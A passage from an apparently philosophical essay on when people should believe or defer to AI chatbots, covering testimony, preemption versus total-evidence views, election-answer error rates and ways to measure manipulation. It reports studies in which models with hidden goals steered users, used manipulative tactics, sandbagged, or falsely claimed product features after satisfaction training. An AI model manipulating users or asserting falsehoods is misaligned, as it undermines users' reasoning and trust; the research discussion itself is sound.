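Iizuka classifies beliefs by what the user does with the output. A user who takes it at face value regards the source as a testifier. A user who draws some other conclusion from it regards the source as an instrument, as when someone who has set a clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and concludes that it is about 1:45. People can regard each other as instruments too. In a famous story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks, concluded that the market was about to fall, and sold.

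A source that someone treats as an instrument can be wrong, as long as its errors follow a stable pattern. Suppose a traveler has noticed that a chatbot always quotes last year's timetable, and knows that every train now leaves half an hour earlier. If the chatbot gives 22:40 for the last train, the traveler can work out that it leaves at 22:10, and is responsible for any mistake in that calculation.

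For users who take answers at face value, Iizuka shows how good filtering could make up for a poor source. Suppose a chatbot's answers are true with probability *a*, and a user correctly tells true answers from false ones with probability *b*, believing only those that seem true. The share of the user's resulting beliefs that are true is:

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

The numerator represents the true answers that the user accepts, and the denominator adds the false ones they accept. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. Iizuka doesn't claim that people filter AI answers this well, and the evidence isn't encouraging. If users filtered only as well as the people in Palod and colleagues' experiment who saw bare answers, about 63% of the beliefs they got from a source that is right 60% of the time would be true. Some wrong train times are easy to spot, but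 22:40 looks as plausible as 22:10.

Iizuka's way of sorting beliefs also conflates accepting a sentence as it stands with regarding its source as a speaker. Travelers, for example, take a departure board at face value without imagining that it is trying to tell them the truth.

### Somebody else's word

The traveler may still be relying on the word of an authority whose claims the chatbot reports. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Edward Mark proposes that language models can report what some authority would say. A person is justified in believing such a report if the authority knows the subject and has asserted the claim somewhere, the model reliably reports what the authority asserted, and the person has good reason to think it does.

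Here the authority is the railway company, which asserts in its timetable when the last train leaves. Mark's proposal suggests a sensible way to divide the blame. The railway is answerable if the timetable has the wrong time, but if the chatbot misreported a correct timetable, the traveler should complain to the chatbot's developers. But a chatbot may combine three timetables and a bus route into a journey that nobody has described. Then there is no earlier assertion for it to report, and the same is true of much advice about a particular patient's medicines.

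The people who wrote the training text seem much less plausible as the speakers. Someone who posted a timetable on a website years ago never told this traveler anything, and had no say in what a developer later built from it. Blaming thousands of such writers would also draw attention away from the developers.

The company that offers the chatbot is a better candidate, since it can decide whether to stand behind the answers and compensate people for wrong ones. If it puts a notice under every answer that the chatbot makes mistakes and that users should check important information, it has arguably refused to give its word, however confident the answer sounds. The traveler then needs some other reason to believe "22:40". Even if the company hasn't told anyone anything, it may still be to blame for carelessness, as a shop may be for a badly stacked shelf.

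Nguyen doubts that trust in an object is always trust in its makers. Goldberg suggests that a person who feels betrayed by a broken iPhone is really holding its manufacturer to account. But a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope cares about how people have used it, and hardly at all about the manufacturer's intentions. Nguyen adds that the makers of machine learning systems often don't understand how the systems work. So the makers' good intentions are a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

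### Treating the chatbot as a speaker

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT have minds and perform full speech acts, which would include assertions, according to Peter Graham's abstract for the UC Irvine conference. If they are right, the chatbot told the traveler about the train in the ordinary sense, and the traveler may believe it on the same terms as they would believe a clerk. The chatbot might also be answerable for what it said, though it is hard to see what holding it to account would involve.

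Another speaker at the conference, Yunlong Cao, argued against attributing minds to computers because experts can in principle explain any output by going through the steps of the algorithm, without referring to thoughts or intentions. But one explanation doesn't always exclude another. A chess program's code fully explains its move, and it can still be useful to say that the program is defending its queen.

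Other arguments don't require the machine to have a mind. Christopher Green, whom Iizuka discusses, focuses on the hearer. He counts a machine's output as testimony if the resulting belief has the same content and standing as one from human testimony, and the hearer uses the same abilities and has the same kind of experience. The train time would then count as testimony, but this doesn't settle the question of responsibility, which depends on more than what happens in the hearer.

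Billy Wheeler's criterion for testimony is whether a source can deceive people or withhold information as the situation requires. In the experiment on the DISARM interface, a chatbot gave people advice while hiding its objective, so Iizuka's doubt that ChatGPT could meet this criterion is now out of date. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also uses an argument about deception, and concludes that we can speak of AI testimony without a special category of "quasi-testimony".

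Tyler Burge's argument for trusting speakers by default can also extend to machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, his Acceptance Principle rests on the reasoning that speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge applied this to computer proofs in 1998, arguing that intelligible output is a sign of reason, if not in the machine then in the people who made it. On this view, people can also trust "22:40" by default, and if the time is false, the fault presumably lies with the machine's makers. Burge later accepted that this kind of entitlement depends partly on experience, because hearers have to perceive the words, but he still thought they don't need to infer that the source is reliable.

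The step from reason to truth is the doubtful one for a language model. Its sentence about trains makes sense partly because the model learned from sensible writing, which doesn't show that anyone or anything was trying to get this train time right. With the sales-tuned chatbot, the reasoning behind the answer was a marketing plan. Burge can reply that human liars also speak intelligibly, yet people are still entitled to believe speakers by default.

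Bell suggests setting aside what chatbots are and reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers. An engineer can learn about a bridge from a model that isn't a bridge, if the two are alike in the relevant ways. Bell adapts three conditions for this kind of reasoning from the philosopher Mary Hesse. The human and the AI system must have observable similarities, those similarities must be what gives the human the property in question, and no known difference can prevent the AI system from having it too. For example, people choosing between two experts consider their track records and biases, because these affect how likely each expert is to be right, and the same considerations apply to choosing between two chatbots.

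One can also change the imagined human. To decide whether to believe the train time, the traveler could picture a clerk who has read every timetable ever printed, sometimes confuses old ones with new ones, and sounds equally sure either way. Most people would check the board after talking to this clerk, unless they had seen the clerk look up today's trains.

This approach is more useful than most of the definitions, but Bell accepts that it works only where the differences don't matter. Those differences include sincerity, vulnerability to the consequences of one's decisions, and being a proper target of resentment, so we can't use the imagined clerk to decide who is answerable for the missed train. The differences may also affect whether we should believe a chatbot. If Sperber is right that speakers are honest largely because hearers might catch them, part of a real clerk's reliability comes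 from the risk of losing their job, which a chatbot doesn't face, although its developers could lose customers.

The philosophers may not need to agree on one answer for every system. John Greco, also at the UC Irvine conference, described several models of how people learn from generative AI, including one that treats it as an external instrument and one that treats it as an artificial agent. He thought different models may suit different technologies. A chatbot that copies the time from a live departures feed is much like a departure board, while one that produces a time from what it learned in training is more like the muddled clerk.

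### Rigged scales and empty promises

If a chatbot can't testify, it can't lie or break its word, but someone may still have abused the trust of the patient who used the sales-tuned one. A butcher who adjusts a scale to read heavy is cheating the customers, although nobody thinks a scale can testify. The customers trust the scale in Nguyen's sense, because they stopped questioning it long ago, and the butcher takes advantage of that. The chatbot's developers did much the same to the patient. They would have manipulated the patient even if the answer had appeared without an "I" or a friendly tone.

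If Cappelen and Dever are right, the chatbot may also have lied to the patient. The developers would then be like an employer who orders a clerk to recommend one brand regardless of what the customer needs, and they would be no less to blame.

Presenting an instrument as a speaker can be wrong even when its answer is accurate. Suppose the train chatbot writes, "I've just checked for you, and I promise it's 22:40." The time is right, but the software checked nothing, and the company's terms of use reject all responsibility for errors. The traveler has a true belief from a fairly reliable source, but holds it partly because of a promise nobody made. If the company paid for taxis whenever the chatbot was wrong, "promise" would be close to the truth.

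Freiman mentions chatbots that use emojis and display their answers as if someone were typing them, and cites Carissa Véliz's argument that emotive language in such products is manipulative. Whether it is manipulative probably depends on what it leads people to assume. A traveler who enjoys the friendly tone and knows they aren't talking to a person may be no worse off.

Humanlike wording can trigger people's habit of believing speakers even when nobody has taken responsibility for the statement, and developers who knowingly choose the wording for that effect are exploiting a heuristic. A defender of the bypassing test can use this point, but it covers only some cases, since a company could accept full legal responsibility for its chatbot's answers and still tune them to sell a brand.

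The defender can't avoid the objection from shortcuts just by denying that chatbots testify, because checking a reliable clock is as sensible a shortcut as asking a reliable clerk. Someone who has compared a chatbot's train times with the station board for months has the kind of evidence Sosa asks for, and a developer who influences them through accurate train times hasn't bypassed their reason. The denial matters more for a newcomer, who has no such record and, if chatbots don't testify, can't fall back on a default trust in speakers. Even then, Sosa allows the newcomer to rely on a friend who says the chatbot is reliable about trains.

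## When deferring to an AI system is warranted

A traveler who hears from a friend that a chatbot is reliable about trains still has to decide how much weight to give its answers, especially when one conflicts with their own memory of the timetable. Philosophers discuss such decisions in terms of epistemic authorities, which are sources much better placed than oneself to get the truth in some domain.

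Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority* that an authority must be substantially more reliable than the person who defers to it. Someone who is right 80% of the time isn't normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority also depends on the person, the domain and the time. Most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children, though they know no more of it than other adults. A doctor who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills has stopped being an authority for that patient.

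Some philosophers think a source is an authority for anyone who believes it is much better placed than they are to know about a subject. Jäger prefers a definition that also requires the belief to be true. On that definition, the carefully tested chatbot can be an authority on medicines for the patient who uses it, but the sales-tuned one can't be an authority on its own brand, however convincing it sounds.

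Philosophers usually define authorities as people who know more than others and inform them through testimony, which seems to exclude AI systems. According to Bell, Rico Hauswald would revise this definition to include AI systems, because people already defer to sources that don't testify or have no beliefs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some systems qualify, such as those that detect diseases in medical scans more accurately than doctors. Since these systems plausibly serve as authorities already, Lange thinks we should reject definitions that require beliefs. Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, however, argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that an AI system can't have genuine expertise, however accurate its predictions, and has at most a weak kind of authority.

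Someone who wants to know whether two drugs are safe to take together can leave that dispute open. They need to know how often the system is right about such questions and how much weight to give their own opinion.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the preemption thesis, which holds that an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces the person's other reasons. The thesis applies when the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to get the truth by believing the authority than by working the question out themselves. Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with independence, and calls believing on authority "a demand of conscientious self-governance". Someone who defers in this way has used their own judgment to choose whom to follow, even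 though they then stop weighing the evidence on each question.

The main argument for preemption, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, appeals to track records. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than I do, I can lower my error rate to the authority's by always following it. If I sometimes prefer my own answer, I will do worse on average.

On the rival total evidence view, the authority's opinion is a strong reason that people should add to the reasons they already have. We can compare the two views with a simple calculation. Suppose a patient asks a system a yes-or-no question about a drug, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to begin with. The system is right about such questions 90% of the time and the patient 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 100 questions, we should expect these results:

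| | Patient right | Patient wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 63 | 27 |
| System wrong | 7 | 3 |

They agree on 66 questions and are right on 63 of those, so an answer they share is right about 95.5% of the time. They disagree on 34 questions, and the system is right on 27 of those, or about 79%.

Both views tell the patient to accept the system's answer every time, and either way the patient gets 90 questions right. The track-record argument is therefore correct about which answer to accept. But a patient who preempts is 90% confident in all 100 answers, while one who adds up the evidence is 95.5% confident in 66 of them and 79% confident in the other 34, and so knows which ones are worth checking. If both patients wanted to be at least 85% sure that a pill was safe before taking it, and both disagreed with the system's answer that it was, the second would call a pharmacist and the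 first would take the pill.

The calculation is easier to extend if we use odds. The system's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the patient's are 7 to 3. When they agree, we multiply the two to get the odds that both are right (9 × 7/3 = 21, or 21 to 1). When they disagree, we divide to get the odds that the system is right (9 ÷ 7/3 ≈ 3.9, or 3.9 to 1). A patient who knows nothing about drug interactions, and so would do no better than a coin toss, has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying or dividing by 1 leaves the system's odds unchanged, so this patient loses nothing by preempting. According to Jäger, some critics of preemption accept that it can be appropriate when a person is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

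The patient's general record may also be a poor guide to a particular question. Suppose they are right 95% of the time about whether two drugs upset their stomach, because they have taken both for years. If they disagree with the system about this, the patient is right about 68% of the time (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045)). A defender of preemption can reply that the system isn't an authority for this patient on this question. That seems correct, but it raises again the problem of how narrowly to define the type of question, which also made cue validity hard to measure.

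People can be wrong about when they know better, though. If patients prefer their own answer, their chance of being right rises from 90% to 95% when they have special knowledge, but falls to 70% when they are only as good as usual. The possible loss is four times the possible gain, so overruling the system improves their accuracy only if they have special knowledge more than 80% of the times they think they do. This is a good practical argument for something close to preemption, at least for people who tend to overrate themselves.

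### What the authority may have missed

Jäger's main objection to preemption is that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense. He said 5,500 feet was enough, told Bocheński to go another way, and flew off without explaining, and Bocheński followed. The instructor may well have been right, but he probably didn't know Bocheński's reasons, which may have been good.

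Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, who defend preemption, reply that when a layperson has a method at least as good as the authority's, the question falls outside the authority's domain. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, anyone can look up on a clear night and find that it isn't. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then also lose their authority over people who look up and do see the comet. This result is odd but perhaps harmless, since people who can see the comet no longer need the astronomer's word.

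Preemption is harder to defend when the person and the authority agree. Katherine Dormandy argues that an authority's opinion and a good reason of one's own together support a belief better than the authority's opinion alone. The rise from 90% to 95.5% is an example, but it depends on the patient's opinion being independent of the system's. If the patient got their opinion from an article that the system also learned from, agreement adds much less. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so a patient should form an opinion before asking and leave it out of the question.

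Asking a second chatbot has the same limitation. If two systems are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, an answer they share is right almost 99% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, a shared answer is right only 90% of the time. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand images, found that all eight models tested failed 461 of its 2,876 problems in all three attempts. At least on those problems, asking another of these models wouldn't have helped.

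Lange thinks AI strengthens the standard objections to preemption, which means replacing one's own reasons with an authority's verdict. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has considered everything they know. Jennifer Lackey has argued that people who grow up trusting bad authorities can't use preemption to correct them, and Lange adds that AI systems can also shape what people see without their noticing. If the system doesn't explain its verdict, a person who defers to it this way gives up their own reasons without getting any others.

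Lange also says that AI systems lack the signs people use to catch a human expert's mistakes, such as hesitation or visible reasoning. This is true of a program that only labels scans, but many chatbots now hedge and display reasoning. In chatbots, however, these signs are often misleading.

### Four reasons to withhold deference

In Lange's own version of the total evidence view, users defer by default to a system that has demonstrated its superior reliability. They withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

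1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

If a patient has kidney disease and forgot to mention it to the system, the fourth condition applies. Lange suggests that the patient can either tell the system and ask again or weigh the new fact against its answer. If a second, equally reliable system disagrees with the first, the two answers cancel out, and the patient is left with their own opinion, which still has a 70% chance of being right. A patient who had set that opinion aside would need to consider it again.

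Defenders of preemption accept some of these exceptions. According to Jäger, Grundmann allows laypeople to reject a claim if other authorities disagree, if the supposed authority has made a logical mistake, or if the claim implies something false in another field. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, likewise defends a version that allows people to rationally disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases.

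The two sides therefore differ less in practice than in their definitions. When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user defers, much as Zagzebski's would. Yet the calculation suggests that a difference of opinion with no special evidence behind it should lower a reasonably well-informed user's confidence from 90% to 79%. Lange's general definition of the view, under which users should add the system's answer to their own reasons, allows for this, but the list of conditions leaves it out.

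A bigger practical difficulty is that users need to know a lot about the system. Lange accepts that few current systems qualify as authorities, because they would need sustained accuracy in a domain, ongoing checks, and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions applies. Some medical imaging systems come close. A general chatbot answers questions about drugs, trains and elections in the same window, which doesn't show where its validated domain ends.

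### Reliable about what

Elections show how much the accuracy of AI answers can depend on the subject and the system. Before the November 2026 midterms, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI chatbots and search tools with questions that Americans were typing into Google. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four, and ChatGPT to one in ten.

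In the NPR story about the study, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website.

A voter who assumed that a chatbot was right 90% of the time about everything could defer to it when they shouldn't. Suppose the voter is right 70% of the time about whether registration is still open, and the chatbot is right two-thirds of the time. When they disagree, the voter has about a 54% chance of being right. By Jäger's definition, the chatbot isn't an authority for this voter on this question, even if it is an excellent authority on chemistry.

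The Washington Post also asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that 48% of the time, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Many of their errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. Chatbots that rely on the same bad website will agree, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

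These error rates alone don't show whether voters should use chatbots, because voters might do worse without them. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people won't spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, he would have recommended an internet search instead of a chatbot, but chatbots had been getting more accurate. For a registration deadline, the alternative is usually the election office's website, which takes a minute to check and which a chatbot is much less likely to improve on.

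Even within one subject, a single accuracy figure can overstate how consistently a model gets similar questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. The test was built from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it doesn't represent everyday use. Still, the results suggest that users who see a model answer one question correctly should be careful about assuming it will get a similar one right.

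The wording of a question can also affect whether a model answers it correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared how models answered differently worded versions of the same questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the median model had an accuracy of 70.6%. The median share of questions that a model answered correctly under every wording was 46.1%, while the median share it answered correctly under at least one wording was 87.2%. A user can therefore check the answer to an important question by asking it again in different words. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though matching answers may both be wrong.

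### Relying too much or too little

People reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants shown bare answers rejected 39% of the correct ones and accepted 53% of the wrong ones. At those rates, people using a system that was right 90% of the time would wrongly reject about 35 out of every 100 answers and wrongly accept about 5, so they would judge only about 60 correctly. If they accepted every answer, they would judge 90 correctly.

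People would presumably accept more answers if they knew the system was that good. Still, the example shows that as systems improve, too little trust can do more damage than too much. Trying to fix one of these mistakes can also cause the other, as when a misplaced hedge leads people to reject a correct answer.

To show that someone relied too much on an AI system, researchers need to show that the person had a better option, for example because they ignored a warning or knew something that should have changed their mind. Researchers often measure over-reliance by counting the wrong answers people accept, but this count doesn't show whether people had a better option. A patient who always follows a system that is right 90% of the time accepts every one of its wrong answers, and may still be doing as well as they can. An expert who accepts a wrong answer they would have spotted on their own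 is a clearer case of over-reliance than a layperson who couldn't have known.

Lange worries that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to AI will eventually lose the skill to check it. Lange argues for this without measuring it, but we can see from the earlier calculation why such a loss might go unnoticed. Suppose a radiologist who is right 70% of the time about some type of scan spends years following a system that is right 90% of the time, and by the end can do no better than guess. The hospital's results wouldn't change, because the system was already making the decisions.

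Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the system's accuracy falls to 60%. With their old skill, the radiologist would have been right in about 61% of disagreements and could have taken over. Now the hospital has to rely on a system that is 60% accurate, and the radiologist may not notice the drop.

Lange thinks the total evidence view reduces this risk because users have to stay alert for the four conditions. That may not be enough, because someone can check whether a scan comes from an approved machine, or whether another system disagrees, without practicing reading scans. It would probably help more if radiologists recorded their own opinion before seeing the system's. They would keep practicing, and their agreement with the system would be better evidence because they had reached their view independently.

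Not every lost skill is worth this effort. Most patients were never able to judge drug interactions, so they have little to lose by relying on a good source. But even they may want some understanding of the answer. Jäger points out that good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasoning was sound and where it went wrong, rather than replace it with the teacher's verdict. A patient who learns why grapefruit juice interferes with one drug will know to ask about it when a doctor prescribes another.

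### Unwarranted and manipulated deference

Deference is unwarranted when a person lets a source settle a question even though their evidence doesn't support relying on it. The fault is in how they give their trust. Deference is manipulated when someone else uses manipulation to induce it. The two are easy to confuse because either can leave a person believing a chatbot they would have done better to doubt.

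Suppose a voter has twice caught a chatbot giving the wrong election date, but still relies on it for the registration deadline because opening the county's website seems like too much trouble. This deference is unwarranted, since the voter has evidence of recurring errors and an easy way to check. But it doesn't follow that anyone manipulated the voter. The developers may have tried hard to get the dates right, and may have put a link to the county's website under the answer.

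The patient with the sales-tuned chatbot is in the opposite position. The developers manipulated this patient, but it is hard to find fault with the patient's trust in the chatbot. Checking Lange's four conditions would not have revealed the problem. The patient asked an ordinary question about medicines, knew of no bias or errors, had heard no disagreement from another authority, and had no special evidence. Like Levy's tourist, the patient trusted the wrong source but wasn't to blame.

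A person can be both manipulated and careless. If the chatbot had pushed one brand in every answer and told the patient to ignore their doctor, a patient who followed its advice would have been both. We shouldn't excuse the developers just because the patient could have noticed the manipulation.

An organization can also manipulate people into trusting a trustworthy source. Suppose a hospital has an excellent system for diagnosing skin cancer, but patients hesitate to use it, so the hospital invents testimonials saying the system saved people's lives. Patients who believe the testimonials now follow a system that is right more often than they are. Whether their deference is warranted depends on whether the system's reliability is enough or they also need good reasons to believe it is reliable, as reductionists about testimony would require. The hospital has manipulated them either way. A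 rival that invented stories about the system's mistakes would also be manipulating people, by getting them to defer too little.

Preemption offers the least protection when a source that has earned people's trust begins to abuse it. Suppose the owners of the carefully tested chatbot secretly take money to recommend one drug, and a patient who has used the chatbot for years vaguely feels that the drug didn't suit them before. If the patient preempts, they set that feeling aside, remain 90% confident in the recommendation because of the chatbot's record, and take the pill. If they give some weight to their own doubt, they are only 79% confident and may call the pharmacist first.

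## Measuring manipulation when shortcuts are allowed

A patient may be unable to tell that a chatbot's owners have started taking money from a drug company, so someone else has to test the chatbot. Testers can count the manipulative tactics in its replies or measure how much it changes people's minds. Both results are hard to interpret if people often make sensible decisions using shortcuts. A reply that appeals to experts can look the same whether or not the experts said what it claims, and a person who changes their mind may have learned something.

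### Google DeepMind's experiments

In a March 2026 study, Akbulut and colleagues used both methods to test Gemini 3 Pro. They define manipulation as getting around or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health in each country. Participants first gave a view from 0 to 100 on a question such as whether police should use live facial recognition, how to divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

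About a third of the participants then read information cards that favored one side. The others exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. Under "non-explicit steering", the model's instructions gave it this goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. Under "explicit steering", they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

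Participants who started neutral or on the favored side counted as strengthened if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the favored end of the scale. Those who started on the other side counted as changing sides if they crossed the midpoint. The percentages below follow from the counts and odds ratios in the study.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
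|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance: strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model had the largest effect in finance, where explicit steering made the odds of changing sides 3.4 times what they were with cards, compared with 2.1 times for policy and 1.4 times for health. Some participants also acted on their new views. About 40% agreed to sign a petition on the policy after talking to the model, compared with 34% after reading cards, and about 61% risked a bonus payment on their chosen investment, compared with 52%. The model made no significant difference to donations or to spending on supplements. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on almost every measure.

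Akbulut and colleagues call this "persuasive efficacy" because it includes honest persuasion as well as manipulation. They suggest that talking to the model may have helped people understand the financial details better than the cards did. The cards also involved shortcuts. In the health experiments they were reviews from a focus group, which may be why they worked so well there. The researchers invented the funds and supplements, partly to avoid doing real harm, so nobody can say whether the people who changed their minds ended up closer to the truth.

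The researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight "manipulative cues". It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two kinds of steering had statistically indistinguishable effects on people's policy views and actions.

Individual cues didn't predict success consistently either. The model was less likely to persuade people in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't establish causation. A model may appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little.

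### Would the rules flag an honest reply?

The table gives Akbulut and colleagues' definition of each cue and an invented example of an honest statement that the definition might also cover.

| Cue | What the definition describes | Honest statement it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a danger or making one up | None, if the judge knows how serious the danger is |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | None, if the judge knows how likely the reward is |
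| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad qualities to an out-group, including blaming it unfairly | Tobacco companies hid research on smoking |
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have done wrong or caused harm | Smoking in the car harms the child in the back seat |
| Doubt in one's environment | Raising questions about what other people or institutions say | This "journal" is a drug company's advertising |
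| Doubt in one's perception | Questioning someone's views, abilities or memory | The dose on the label is half what the patient remembers |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow a group's norms | Nearly all surgeons wash their hands, and a trainee should too |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | Voter registration closes tonight |

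Only the definitions of fear and false promises clearly exclude honest statements. A sensible judge would probably excuse the voter registration reminder because the cue's name includes the word "false", but the definition doesn't require the deadline to be false. Even where a definition excludes honest statements, the judge has to know the facts to apply it. A judge can't tell from a transcript alone whether a warning about a drug exaggerates the danger.

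The AI judge classified about 95% of clear examples correctly. On harder replies, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Experts agreed with the judge slightly more often than chance would predict, and with the lay raters slightly less often. Some of this disagreement may come from careless rating, but people could also reasonably disagree about whether the same warning was excessive.

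*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 15 strategies, including "Authority Faking". The definition of this strategy covers fabricating or exaggerating the AI's own authority, or that of outside sources, to stop people asking questions. A chatbot that accurately reports a medicines regulator's advice does neither. But the more detailed rule for judges describes an AI that relies on "borrowing external endorsement" rather than logic, and its examples include citing industry experts and research reports, which don't have to be fake. A chatbot that says "the regulator advises against taking these together, so please don't" has borrowed an endorsement and given no argument. Whether this counts as Authority Faking under the rule then depends on whether the chatbot meant to suppress the user's own thinking.

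Similarly, the definition of "False Urgency" requires "groundless panic", but the detailed rule mentions phrases such as "must act immediately" without saying that the panic must be groundless. A chatbot that tells someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance now uses this kind of language.

Judges have some evidence of intent, because they can read the reasoning the model writes before each reply. The models also have hidden goals and a description of the user's weaknesses, so suspicion is more reasonable here than in ordinary use. But judges are instructed that even one extra sentence of sympathy can be manipulation and that they should not "give 0 lightly". When the researchers instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect users' autonomy, its scores fell for emotional blackmail but rose for "Strategic Sandbagging", which includes false displays of neutrality. Yue and colleagues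 accept that this increase may reflect cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation.

The benchmark also scores how well users resist. The users are language models instructed to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targets a weakness. The judge lowers the resistance score when a user's perception of risk or way of deciding changes, so a user could lose points for learning that a drug is dangerous. Across the 13 models and five types of scenario, manipulation and resistance scores were strongly negatively correlated (-0.89), but the same judge gave both scores from the same conversations. Its manipulation scores correlated only moderately (0.46) with those of human raters.

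### A measure based on cues

Rules like these can still find replies that deserve a closer look. To tell honest uses of a shortcut from exploitative ones, testers need to know how the cue relates to the truth. The procedure below is a proposal that combines the answers to the objection from shortcuts, not an existing standard.

1. Name the cue, and say what people take it to indicate. For a citation, this might be that a real study supports the answer.
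2. Measure the cue's validity in the setting where people will use the system, by comparing how often answers with the cue and answers without it are right.
3. Measure how much weight users give the cue, by showing the same answers with and without it to different people.
4. Check whether the system produces the cue regardless of the truth.
5. Tell some users that the cue carries no information in this setting, and see how much of its effect remains.

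The comparison between validity and weight comes from Egon Brunswik's "lens model" of judgment. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) similarly compares how strongly a personal attribute affects the answers of AI-simulated survey respondents with how strongly it relates to real people's answers.

Testers can estimate how much a cue matters to users from their repeated judgments. Just asking users isn't enough, because people have only partial insight into the weights they use, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of what people reward in AI responses, notes. Testers should make separate estimates for right and wrong answers, because a cue may also help people check them. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated correct statements as more accurate when they came with citations, and seemed to rate incorrect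 ones as less accurate. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), by contrast, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

For the fourth step, testers could adapt the "Bullshit Index" that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use to measure indifference to truth. They estimate the probability *p* that a model internally gives to a statement, and record whether the model asserts it (*y* = 1) or denies it (*y* = 0). The index is:

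1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

Here *r* is the correlation between the two. If the model asserts likely and unlikely statements equally often, *r* is zero and the index is 1. If its assertions closely follow its beliefs, the index is near 0. A consistent liar also scores near 0, because *r* is then close to −1, so testers must also check the sign of *r*. To apply the index to citations, they could let *y* record whether the model attached one.

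Liang and colleagues found that training models for user satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. In a simulated shop, a model given information that a product lacked a feature claimed the product had it 12% of the time before this training and 68% afterward. The models were small and are now old, but the method should work on any model whose probabilities testers can read. It also distinguishes indifference to the truth from honest error. A model that has learned a mistake from a textbook may include an invalid cue in its answers, but the cue still depends on what the model represents as true.

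The last step adapts the test of telling people that a default or frame carries no information. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar study, in which 5,151 Americans saw a chatbot's answer, in most cases with a confidence rating or sources. Participants thought answers marked as high-confidence were slightly more accurate than those marked as low-confidence (3.77 against 3.62 on a five-point scale). The type of indicator also had a small effect on trust, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. But by then they no longer needed a cue. To find out whether people had treated the rating as evidence, the researchers would have had to tell them the ratings were random without revealing whether the answer was right.

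The interface in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* greatly reduced a chatbot's influence. It revealed the chatbot's hidden incentives and labeled its tactics at the same time, so either could have made people more skeptical. Every participant talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim, so we can't tell whether the same labels would have turned people against an honest one.

### An invented example

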